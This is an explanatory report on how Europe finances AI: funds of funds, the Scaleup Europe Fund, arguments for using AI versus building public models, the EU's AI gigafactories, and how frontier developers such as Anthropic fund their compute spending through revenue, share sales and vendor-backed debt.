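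### A fund that invests in other funds

The European Tech Champions Initiative is a fund of funds, meaning that it invests in private growth funds, which then choose the companies. The European Investment Bank (EIB) Group, which the member states own, launched it in 2023 with France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium and the Netherlands.

This first fund of funds has €3.9 billion. According to the EIB (2026), it has helped create 15 "mega-funds", each with a target of at least €1 billion, and these have backed 45 companies. Twelve of those companies are now worth more than €1 billion. In one typical deal, the Initiative put €260 million into Jolt Capital V, a French fund that aims to raise €1 billion for technologies such as AI and semiconductors (DevelopmentAid, *EIB puts €260 million into European deep tech fund*). A public commitment this large makes it easier for a manager to persuade pension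 funds and insurers to invest.

The Initiative's best-known companies include DeepL, a German firm that trains its own translation models, and Odoo, a Belgian maker of business software. A fund of funds has little influence over what happens to such companies. Cognigy, another of the Initiative's German companies, agreed in 2025 to be bought by the Israeli software company NICE for about $955 million.

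A second, larger phase began in July 2026. It has a target of up to €15 billion and will also support mid-sized growth funds of more than €300 million, according to EIF's *Europe launches €80 billion investment alliance to scale up tech leaders* (2026). The €80 billion in the title is the total investment the EIB Group hopes will follow, including what other investors put into the same funds and companies. Some of those investors would have invested anyway.

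On 9 November the EIB Group announced that more than €10 billion would go to growing technology companies. onvista's *EU-Förderbank* (2026) presented this as a joint effort by the bank, seven states and private investors. The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026) reports more precisely that seven member states are committing about €2 billion to the fund of funds. Fourteen institutions, including APG, Santander and BBVA, have declared an intention to invest the other €8 billion or more in Europe's innovation and scale-up market as a whole, and none of it has to go into the Initiative.

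The table separates commitments from hopes in both programmes.

| Programme | Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaleup Europe Fund | European Commission | €1 billion | Committed |
| | ABP | €250 million | Committed |
| | EIFO | €200 million | Committed |
| | Whole fund | About €5 billion | Target |
| Tech Champions Initiative, second phase | Seven member states | About €2 billion | Committed |
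| | EIB Group | Up to €1.25 billion | Promised maximum |
| | Whole fund of funds | Up to €15 billion | Target |
| | Total investment in companies | Up to €80 billion | Hope |
| Wider scale-up market | Fourteen institutions | More than €8 billion | Declared intention |

Didymus reports the two smaller commitments to the Scaleup Europe Fund in *ABP commits €250m to EQT-run Scaleup Europe Fund* (2026) and *EIFO anchors EQT-managed European scaleup fund with €200m commitment*. Other founding investors have also contributed, so the fund has more than the €1.45 billion in those rows.

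The second phase of the Initiative has started well below its target. Paperjam's *Tech Champions* gives a slightly higher total of €2.17 billion, including €50 million from Luxembourg. Even if the EIB Group adds its full €1.25 billion to this, the total would be about €3.4 billion, less than in the first phase. France and Belgium helped found the Initiative but are not among the seven states. French money is instead part of the €8 billion, through the Tibi initiative, under which French institutions pledge to invest in technology funds.

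Investors sometimes don't follow through on declared intentions. The Polish development bank BGK was among the possible founders that the Commission gathered for the Scaleup Europe Fund in October 2025, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission partners with private investors to set up multi-billion Scaleup Europe Fund* (2025). Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises EQT in Its Role as Investment Manager* (2026) does not include BGK in its August 2026 list of founders. Announcements can also count the same money twice. ABP's €250 million for the Scaleup Europe Fund might also count toward the €8 billion, since APG is one of the fourteen institutions.

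The Commission and the EIB Group also launched a European Institutional Investors Pact in late September to encourage more long-term investment in technology companies. The pact is voluntary and had 13 backers at launch, according to XOL Africa's *EU, EIB launch pact to attract institutional capital for European tech scale-ups* (2026). Such declarations don't themselves give companies money to buy chips, but they may be useful if they lead pension funds to hire people who understand growth investing.

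### How much one company could get

If the Scaleup Europe Fund reaches €5 billion and invests in 30 to 35 companies, each will receive €143–167 million on average, before the manager's fees. EQT plans to invest much more in the most successful companies, but if it put €500 million, a tenth of the target, into a company that then failed, the remaining €4.5 billion would have to grow by 11% to make up the loss, and if it put in €2.5 billion, the rest would have to double.

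These sums are large for a satellite maker or a software company but small for a frontier developer. At $1.16 to the euro, €500 million would cover about five days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and €5 billion would cover less than eight weeks. Mistral spends far less than Anthropic, but its September round came to €3 billion, ten times the most EQT plans to invest at once.

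The fund would also struggle to keep its share of a company that raises money often. Keeping a 5% share of a company that raises €3 billion a year would cost €150 million a year, and the total would reach €500 million early in the fourth year.

EQT answers that the fund can lead "round after round" and bring in global investors, corporations and strategic partners, so that each euro it invests attracts others. A lead investor can have this effect. If the fund put €300 million into a €1.5 billion round, it would have helped to raise five times its own contribution. But much of the remaining €1.2 billion might come from outside Europe, as it did in ICEYE's case, where American and Qatari investors took part.

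The Tech Champions Initiative could eventually give more funds this ability. The EIF expects it to support up to 45 mega-funds that invest an average of €200 million in each company. A €1 billion fund could make only five investments of that size, so most of these funds would have to be much larger or take unusually concentrated risks. Several funds could invest in the same developer, but each would have to decide separately that the price was acceptable.

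None of these managers has a duty to fund a frontier developer. EQT chooses companies "on commercial grounds alone", but a European substitute for American AI would protect many businesses that pay the fund nothing. If satellite and business software companies offer better returns, a well-run fund will invest in them instead. The EIC acknowledges this, saying the fund supports companies "without controlling market outcomes". That suits governments that mainly want more successful technology companies, but one that wants a frontier developer in particular would depend on managers with a different goal.

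### When the best offer comes from America

The preference for European exits could also conflict with the fund's promise of strong returns. Suppose the fund is selling its 10% stake in a company, and an American buyer offers €4 billion for the whole company while a European buyer offers €3 billion. Choosing the European buyer would cost the fund €100 million. If the fund has reached its €5 billion target, the Commission would bear a fifth of that loss, or €20 million, while the pension funds, foundations and other investors would bear the remaining €80 million, which is most of the cost of a public policy.

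The fund could also lose deals because of the restriction. Suppose there is an even chance that the American buyer will appear. The company's expected sale price is then €3.5 billion for an investor who may accept any offer and €3 billion for one who may sell only in Europe, so the restricted investor should pay about 14% less for its shares at the start. Founders with a choice would take the American fund's money, and the European fund would be left with companies that had no better offer. If it matched the American price instead, its investors would earn less.

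The fund's rules are softer than those in this example, because they express a preference and leave the details to each deal. Its investors also knew about the strategic aims before they joined. Fondazione Compagnia di San Paolo, one of the Italian foundations, told Science|Business that the fund was a way to increase the impact of its work. A pension fund has less freedom to invest for that reason, since its first duty is to its members.

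A small shareholder can't normally decide who buys a company, either. If the fund did put €300 million into ICEYE, it owns at most about 3% of the company. To stop a sale to an American buyer or keep patents in Europe, it would need a contractual veto, and founders and other investors would want something in return. Some companies would lose little by agreeing. ICEYE sells to European governments that may prefer a supplier under European control, and some of Mistral's customers have the same preference. A company that earns most of its revenue in the US would lose much more.

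EQT's description of the fund doesn't directly address this objection, because it doesn't mention the preference for European exits. The fund's managers present commercial success and European roots as compatible. In *Why We're Excited to Lead the Scaleup Europe Fund*, Franzén, Englesson and colleagues recall that the belief that founders had to go to Silicon Valley was a bigger obstacle for EQT's early venture business than competition from other funds. They argue that companies have often lacked the growth capital and support to expand while staying in Europe. EQT also backs EU reforms that would make it easier for companies to expand across the continent. If those reforms produced European buyers and stock markets willing to pay American prices, the fund could keep its strategic promise without giving up much on price. Until then, its managers will sometimes have to choose between a better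 price and a European buyer.

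## The case for funding AI use or public models instead

Governments that back Mistral, or set up growth funds in the hope of producing a European frontier developer, assume that Europe needs one. Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, argues in *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) that it doesn't, and that the EU would gain more by using the best AI available and regulating it well. Supporters of public AI also doubt that Europe should race the American companies, but they want Europe to have its own publicly funded models that are free for anyone to use.

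### Bruegel's case for using AI

A lead at the frontier is probably temporary, according to Bruegel. Computing quickly becomes more efficient, so later developers can reach the same level for less money. The leaders also can't stop others from learning from their models. Bruegel cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose success in early 2025 reportedly relied on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If followers can catch up this easily, Europe can let others pay for frontier development.

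Using AI could also be worth far more than selling it. The EU's economy produces roughly €18 trillion a year, so a hypothetical 0.5% increase from AI would add €90 billion a year. A hypothetical European developer with €20 billion in annual revenue and a 25% profit margin would earn €5 billion. A rule that pushes customers toward European suppliers could therefore backfire. If it left businesses with weaker models and reduced their gain by a tenth, they would lose €9 billion a year, more than the developer's whole profit.

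Bruegel sees an opening for Europe in using AI because the US, despite its lead in development, has not yet worked out how to turn AI use into higher productivity. European manufacturers could fine-tune existing models by training them further on small datasets from their own businesses. Bruegel also wants regulation and support policies that encourage employers to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, partly so that the public accepts the technology.

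It is less clear what public money would add. If a €100,000 system saves a factory €200,000, the owner will buy it without a subsidy. Support makes a difference when an obstacle keeps companies from adopting useful AI, for example when a small company has nobody who can set the system up, or when the first user in an industry makes expensive mistakes that others learn from. The EU's Apply AI strategy, announced in October 2025, plans to spend more than €1 billion on AI in important sectors. Tarkowski and Sieker (2026), in *European Public AI*, warn that the strategy could mainly subsidise private firms.

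Bruegel also doubts that European ownership would give Europeans much control over how a company behaves. A European developer could build a biased model as easily as an American developer could, and Bruegel thinks the French IT company Capgemini arguably went against European standards in a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency. It would rather apply EU law evenly to every supplier, and suggests making digital enforcement more independent by moving it out of the Commission. This is a good answer to concerns about how AI companies behave, but it doesn't address the concern that a foreign supplier might cut Europe off.

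### If access is refused or the price goes up

Bruegel's proposals include regulated access to critical inputs, which it credits with helping industries that relied on electricity and telecommunications to grow. Regulators made the owners of power and telephone networks carry competitors' power or calls on fair terms. Bruegel doesn't explain how this would work for AI. A regulator might require large developers and cloud companies to serve all European customers on equal terms, or stop a developer that also sells legal software from keeping its best model for its own product.

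Such rules would matter most if customers had few alternatives. Suppose the best model is worth €100 a month per employee to a bank. An open-weight model is worth €80 and costs €10 to run, so the bank gains €70 from using it. The developer of the best model can then charge at most €30, because at any higher price the bank would do better with the open model. If the bank had no alternative, the developer could charge almost €100. Competition will therefore hold prices down and leave a regulator little to do if Bruegel is right that followers stay close to the leading developers, but otherwise the regulator will face a few powerful companies with good reason to resist the rules.

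*AI Preparedness*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five possible futures. In one, "Plateau", progress slows, open-weight models spread and Europe closes the gap, so it can concentrate on using AI. In another, "Big AI", a few companies pull ahead and could restrict access or demand concessions. Bruegel's advice suits "Plateau" much better than "Big AI". AI progress has not slowed so far, but that doesn't mean a few companies will pull ahead, because followers may copy the leaders as quickly as the leaders improve.

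Regulated access would also do little if an American developer refused to supply the EU at all. Unlike a power grid, the developer can leave the EU market. It must also obey the US government, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

Bruegel favours a reserve that would limit investment in computing and cloud capacity to what the European economy needs to keep going during a disruption. It would also promote open-source software. With enough chips and downloaded open-weight models, Europe could replace some of what it lost at a fraction of the cost of a frontier developer. But the models would gradually go out of date, and Europe would need people who can maintain and improve them. Those people may be hard to keep if nobody in Europe trains large models.

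Even with secure access to frontier models, the EU would lose out financially by not developing them if most of the profit in AI went to frontier developers. The evidence so far mostly supports Bruegel. Anthropic ran at a loss in 2025, mainly because of the compute it rents from cloud companies, which buy most of their chips from Nvidia. Selling compute to frontier developers was a much better business that year than developing frontier models. Investors have also put a high value on Legora, a legal-software company without its own model.

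But developers are losing money partly because they are investing, and they may become very profitable if their revenue keeps growing faster than their costs. European companies that build on American technology also don't receive most of the money now. Tarkowski and Sieker cite an estimate by Cigref, an association of large French users of IT, that Europeans spend €264 billion a year on cloud services and software, with 83% going to American providers. This is revenue rather than profit, and most of it has little to do with AI. Still, it suggests that if Europe only uses AI, much of its spending will go abroad.

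### Models as public infrastructure

Tarkowski and Sieker think a rush to use AI would leave European services built on infrastructure that Europe doesn't control. They propose treating AI as public infrastructure instead. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung commissioned their proposal, according to Open Future's *European Public AI Policy Brief* (2026).

Advocates of public AI want everyone to have access to it on equal terms, and want it to serve public goals that the market neglects. Public bodies would fund, run or at least oversee it. The same principles would apply to computing capacity, data, models, software and applications, because a public model that depends on a private company at every other stage would still leave Europe dependent.

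The plan centres on a family of models that would stay open-source permanently. This goes further than open-weight models such as Mistral's. Users would get the parameters, code, design and documentation of the training data, and they could study, change and share everything. The family would include a large general-purpose model at or near the frontier, and smaller ones for tasks such as translation, speech and science, which would run on cheaper hardware.

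A good economic argument for public models is that another copy of a trained model costs almost nothing, so charging for it keeps out some users who would have benefited. A public model could be free, and any European company could build on it without worrying that the supplier would raise the price, change the licence or sell itself to an American buyer. Users would still have to pay for the chips that run it. Mistral might lose customers to it, so a government would have to think carefully before funding both.

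Tarkowski and Sieker don't expect public models to overtake those of the American companies, and they concede that even matching the best commercial models may be neither feasible nor desirable. They point to DeepSeek and another open model, K2-Think, as evidence that developers can build capable models with limited resources. A public developer would therefore be a follower, and its prospects would depend on the same copying that Bruegel's argument relies on.

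If the models were open, American and Chinese companies could use them too, without having paid for them. Tarkowski and Sieker would share the expense by inviting countries such as the UK, Norway, Canada, South Korea, Brazil and India to pool chips, data and software. Misuse is harder to deal with because nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it. That would be a serious problem if the model had hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos. CFG wants the EU to fund research that makes open models harder to misuse, but until that research succeeds, a public developer might have to keep its most capable models closed.

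### A "CERN for AI"

CFG proposes that a single institution, a "CERN for AI", should build Europe's public models. The name refers to the physics laboratory near Geneva, which is funded jointly by its mostly European member states. The AI institution would have frontier-scale compute and a jointly governed staff to train models and do safety research. It would also work with what CFG calls "bridge powers", such as the UK, Canada and Japan.

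The comparison with CERN has limits. CERN builds machines that no company would pay for, whereas companies spend far more on frontier AI than any government does. CERN can also use an accelerator for decades, while a leading model is out of date within a year or so. CFG notes that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. If that continues, a fixed budget that pays for one frontier training run today would cover about a fourteenth of one in three years (1 ÷ 2.4³), and EU budgets run for seven years. The comparison works better for safety research, which companies have weaker reasons to fund and whose results stay useful for longer.

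CFG lists the "CERN for AI" among its long-term options. It puts faster permits for data centres and better pay for public AI experts first, since the institution would need both. CFG chose 20 policies from a longlist of more than 40 because they seemed useful in all five of its future scenarios.

### What the EU funds now

OpenEuroLLM, the EU's main project for building open language models, began in early 2025 and will last three years. It has received nearly €40 million to develop a family of multilingual, open-source models. If it spent all of this on renting chips, it could pay for only about two training runs of 10²⁵ operations at the prices Denain and Wu assume, with nothing left for staff or experiments. OpenEuroLLM therefore can't produce a large model unless it gets most of its compute from public supercomputers.

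Training runs of 10²⁵ operations are no longer exceptional. Tarkowski and Sieker, using Epoch AI's data, report that 33 models had reached that scale by June 2025. Only two were European, both from Mistral.

The Commission's Large AI Grand Challenge was smaller still, awarding four companies €1 million and eight million hours of computing time. Even the whole prize would have covered only about three-quarters of one run of 10²⁵ operations on the chips in Denain and Wu's example. The companies could meet their obligations by publishing their research findings or releasing their models under a non-commercial licence. European businesses could learn from either but couldn't build products on those models.

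The Apply AI strategy also announced a Frontier AI Initiative to speed up work on advanced models, including some for space, manufacturing and the Earth system. Tarkowski and Sieker consider it the most important part of the EU's plans for public AI, but in January 2026 they found it largely unclear how the initiative would build on existing projects. Member states also have their own models, such as Spain's Alia, Poland's PLLuM, Sweden's GPT-SW3 and Germany's Teuken.

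### The AI gigafactories

The AI gigafactories are by far the largest public programme. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, opened a call for bids on 30 July 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out plans for seven sites, with a minimum size measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents.

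| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Additional EU money per site for expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The EU has committed only the €1 billion for the first phase. The other €4 billion depends on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028. Member states must at least match what the EU pays, so public money could reach €10 billion if the expansion goes ahead. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, another €20 billion is expected from private investors, which would bring the total to the €30 billion in the Commission's announcements.

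At $1.16 to the euro, OpenEuroLLM's three-year budget would cover about ten hours of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's firm commitment to the gigafactories would cover less than eleven days.

The EU's share may not exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. If the equipment for the first phase of a large site costs €1.2 billion, the EU can pay €200 million and the member states must add at least as much, bringing the public share to at least a third. The companies that build the site must first raise the whole €1.2 billion. Public bodies pay only once the site opens, by buying computing time over five years. This protects taxpayers if the site never opens, and having a guaranteed customer makes it easier for the builders to borrow.

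In October the Commission moved the deadline for bids from 12 November 2026 to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This was probably less serious than it sounds, because companies often submit large bids at the last moment. In November, for example, Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton announced a joint bid for a Nordic-Baltic site, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). The deadline for medium sites has since moved again, to 4 February 2027, because some member states needed more time to approve their share of the money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

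The builders have up to 18 months after signing a contract to open their sites. If the first contracts are signed in spring 2027, the sites should be running by autumn 2028. Expansion could take another year once the money is available.

### Who would use the gigafactories

Researchers, public authorities and companies of all sizes may use the sites. At medium sites, half of the computing time that public bodies initially buy will go to platforms on which experts can train and adapt models, and half to ready-made AI services, which suit public administrations and small businesses. At large sites, 60% will go to the platforms and 40% to ready-made services. So part of the programme pays for AI use, as Bruegel would like, even though politicians mostly present it as a way to build European AI.

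A large site could also train a public model. At the 25% of peak speed that Denain and Wu assume, its first 40,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in under 12 days. If public bodies had bought a quarter of the site's capacity, their share could finish the run in about 46 days. A run fifty times larger would occupy the entire site for about 19 months. The operator must give public users a single large block of chips for heavy jobs such as training, but only on a "best-efforts basis".

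The rest of the capacity is for sale, including to buyers outside Europe. Global cloud companies may become anchor customers (large customers whose long contracts make a site viable). The services they offer there may fall outside the sovereignty conditions that apply to the site. A public oversight body must approve access agreements with non-European entities if they raise security or strategic concerns.

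Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) objects that the likeliest anchor customers are the American companies on which the EU wants to depend less. Tarkowski and Sieker had already pointed out that Europe has only one leading lab, Mistral, that could be an anchor customer, and proposed gathering many smaller customers instead. EuroHPC JU's rules ask bidders to widen their customer base over time, and an operator would struggle to fill a site with small European customers from the first day. Having the chips in Europe also gives some protection, because if an American order shut down a cloud company's service, the operator might be able to rent the same chips to someone else. But most of the chips will be American (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, 2026), so the sites would share Mistral's dependence on American suppliers.

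### Can public institutions build good models?

Public institutions pay much less than frontier developers. OpenEuroLLM's budget is about €13 million a year, which would employ 65 researchers at €200,000 each if the project spent it on nothing else. The best AI researchers can earn many times that salary. In response, CFG proposes hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. That would mean paying some of them more than ministers, which is politically awkward but cheap compared with buying chips. Some researchers would also accept less money for the freedom to publish, as many academics do, provided they had enough compute to do interesting work.

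Slow procurement is a harder problem. The gigafactories were in the Commission's plans by April 2025, so they will take about three and a half years to open even if they stay on schedule. Joint funding causes some of the delay because it has to wait for national budgets. CFG suggests special zones where data centres get permits quickly, and small research agencies, such as Germany's SPRIND, that have more freedom than ordinary ministries. EuroHPC JU also favours bids with the newest chips, so the sites need not open with old hardware. But a public developer would still have to make many decisions that can't wait for a tender, such as whether to double the size of a training run after a promising experiment.

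The EU also spreads its money widely. OpenEuroLLM, the Grand Challenge and the national models have all worked on overlapping problems with small budgets. The 2025 plan for gigafactories had up to five sites and a €20 billion fund, according to Tarkowski and Sieker, whereas the 2026 call has seven sites and at most €10 billion of public money. Spreading money does little harm when the aim is to serve many users, since a hospital in Spain and a factory in Poland don't need the same cluster of chips. But a large training run needs thousands of chips working together and a team that learns from each attempt.

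A "CERN for AI" would address this by putting the money and staff in one place. Most of the countries paying for it would then have to accept that the building and many of the jobs were in another country. They have accepted this at CERN for decades, but in the gigafactory programme each government that pays for a site can hope to host it.

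## What staying at the frontier costs and how the leaders pay for it

A European developer, whether public or private, would compete with companies that multiply their spending on compute every year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

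OpenAI started from a higher base. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and that its president, Greg Brockman, gave the same figure in testimony. Most of the detailed evidence on how a frontier developer pays its bills comes from Anthropic's stock-market filings.

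These totals cover experiments and running models for customers as well as final training runs. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) forecast that the largest single training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Anthropic now spends $1 billion on compute about every nine days.

### What a gigawatt costs

Developers often measure computing capacity by the electric power it needs. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. It expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

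Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers account for 60% of the total cost over the life of the site. The factors Epoch AI uses to convert building costs into annual ones imply that about $24 billion of the building cost goes on servers and the network between them, and about $14 billion on the building, its cooling, the substations and the outside cables. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the computing hardware at $30 billion and the other costs at the same $14 billion.

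Chips lose value much sooner than buildings. The site costs $8.5 billion a year when each part's cost is spread over its useful life and a normal return for investors is included. That would rise to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years, and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven.

Electricity is a small part of the total cost. At the American price in Epoch AI's model, 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the site's electricity would cost about $590 million a year. If electricity cost twice as much at a European site, the total annual cost would rise by only 7%. Chip prices are therefore a much bigger obstacle for Europe than power prices, although getting a large enough grid connection may still take years.

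The Commission hopes to see €30 billion invested in its seven AI gigafactories. At $1.16 to the euro, that is $34.8 billion, slightly less than the cost of a single typical one-gigawatt site in the United States.

### How far European money would go

Anthropic's third-quarter spending of $10 billion works out at about $109 million a day. If the Scaleup Europe Fund reaches its target of €5 billion ($5.8 billion), the whole fund would cover about 53 days of spending at that rate. Mistral's €3 billion round would cover 32 days. A single investment of €100 million, which is large for a European growth fund, would cover just over one day.

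If Anthropic's spending grows fourfold a year for two more years, it will be 16 times as high, at $160 billion a quarter. The table also shows how much it will spend if spending only doubles each year.

| | At the rate of Q3 2026 | After two years of doubling | After two years of quadrupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Scaleup Europe Fund (€5 billion) | 53 days | 13 days | 3.3 days |
| Mistral's September round (€3 billion) | 32 days | 8 days | 2 days |
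| One investment of €100 million | 26 hours | 6.4 hours | 1.6 hours |

These comparisons exaggerate how much a European company would need, because a developer with fewer customers needs less compute to serve them and a follower can skip some of the experiments. But the table shows how quickly a fixed fund shrinks relative to the leaders. The Scaleup Europe Fund will invest over several years, and the last of its money may matter far less in this market when it is invested than it would today.

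### Why spending may stop quadrupling

At $160 billion a quarter, Anthropic alone would spend $640 billion a year. Global investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3% of US GDP.

For a while, the leaders can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's supply. For them to keep quadrupling it, total investment would have to more than double every year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion by 2029, even though chips keep delivering more compute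 per dollar. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

Anthropic's contracts also point to slower growth. About $70 billion of its committed spending falls due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If its spending grew fourfold a year, or about 41% a quarter, it would rise from $10 billion a quarter to $14, $20, $28 and $40 billion over the next four quarters, a total of $102 billion. To grow that fast, Anthropic would have to buy about $32 billion of capacity during the year beyond these commitments. It might well do so, since it bought a great deal at short notice in 2026.

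Higher prices also caused part of the recent rise. The hourly cost of renting a chip increased by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and Anthropic paid a premium for the capacity it rented at short notice. Its spending could therefore grow more slowly for a time while its computing power grew as fast as before, so such a slowdown would be little comfort to a European developer.

### Revenue and share sales

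The five leading developers raise money in different ways. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that can pay for compute with profits from their other businesses. SpaceXAI's parent, SpaceX, raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have no rich parent company, so they are the better guide for a European company.

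OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has grown even faster than their spending on compute. Their combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI (2026). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. But growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, so Anthropic could afford to quadruple its compute spending if it kept up that pace.

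Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing in which the company blamed two expenses. It spent $5 billion, roughly half of its compute bill, on short-term commitments at prices well above those in its long contracts. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

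By 2026 Anthropic was close to paying its current bills from sales. By late October it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors, according to Mowshowitz. That money now serves largely as a reserve, which reassures the companies that build data centres for Anthropic years in advance.

That reserve has since grown. In May 2026, Anthropic sold $65 billion of shares, less than 7% of the company, at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Mistral sold 14.5% of its shares to raise €1.7 billion in its Series C. OpenAI's last completed round, in March, valued it at $852 billion (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026).

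Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) reported that the public offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. Seven suppliers of chips, memory and cloud services (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC) bought another $26 billion of shares at the same time and price. In total, Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees for about 8% of the company. That is €101 billion, or twenty times the target of the Scaleup Europe Fund.

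The founders kept control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company they own has 50.1% of the votes on most questions, and suppliers hold mostly non-voting shares. Few companies could get investors to accept such terms, but Anthropic could choose among willing investors.

OpenAI may follow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI was aiming for a private valuation of $1.25 trillion, less than it had previously hoped for.

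### Suppliers that also invest and lend

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, but by 30 June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). These leases were worth more than twice what it had raised by selling shares and notes. Other companies borrow to build the facilities, and they can do so because Anthropic has promised to rent them.

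Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have also invested in it, and they both buy its models and sell competing ones. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's warning that suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic also agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI, a direct rival, for up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. By October, its deals with SpaceX were worth up to $120.5 billion.

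Some of Anthropic's suppliers lend it money to pay them. Broadcom, an American company that helps Google make its AI chips, offers up to $42 billion to cover rent on chips, at 9% interest. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that the interest is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. Anthropic would owe $1.54 billion after five years for every $1 billion it borrowed this way. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, so Anthropic may not get that money if its sales disappoint, when it would need it most.

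Anthropic has begun to lease dedicated data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct so that it depends less on its rivals. Partners find the land and power and run the sites. The first leases will cost Anthropic $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

### How lenders financed $50 billion of chips and buildings

In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how other companies borrowed nearly all of that sum on the strength of Anthropic's promises to pay rent.

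The larger part is $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Investment funds run by the American firm Apollo led the lenders, who also included Blackstone and several international banks. They lend to AI XPV Platform, a company set up only for this deal, which buys racks of the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loans with interest. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

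A separate company makes the deal easier for lenders to judge because they can see which chips and rent back their loans. They also don't have to compete with Anthropic's other creditors for those assets. They release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never have much more at risk than the value of the equipment they could seize. Epoch AI expected them to have lent around $24 billion by summer 2027.

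The debt comes in three classes.

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment after a default | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | First | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | First | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If the sale doesn't raise enough to repay classes A1 and A2, Broadcom makes up the difference, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $15 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders, who are owed $30 billion, would receive the sale money plus $15 billion from Broadcom, and the B lenders would lose their entire $4.5 billion. If the racks sold for $32 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders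 would get back $2 billion.

Epoch AI calls this vendor-supported financing. Broadcom doesn't have to provide $30 billion upfront, and it gains from every rack that Anthropic leases. The guarantee also makes the loans cheaper. The interest rate on class A2 is 2.75 percentage points lower than on class B, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. The guarantee accounts for only part of this saving, because A2 lenders are also repaid before B lenders.

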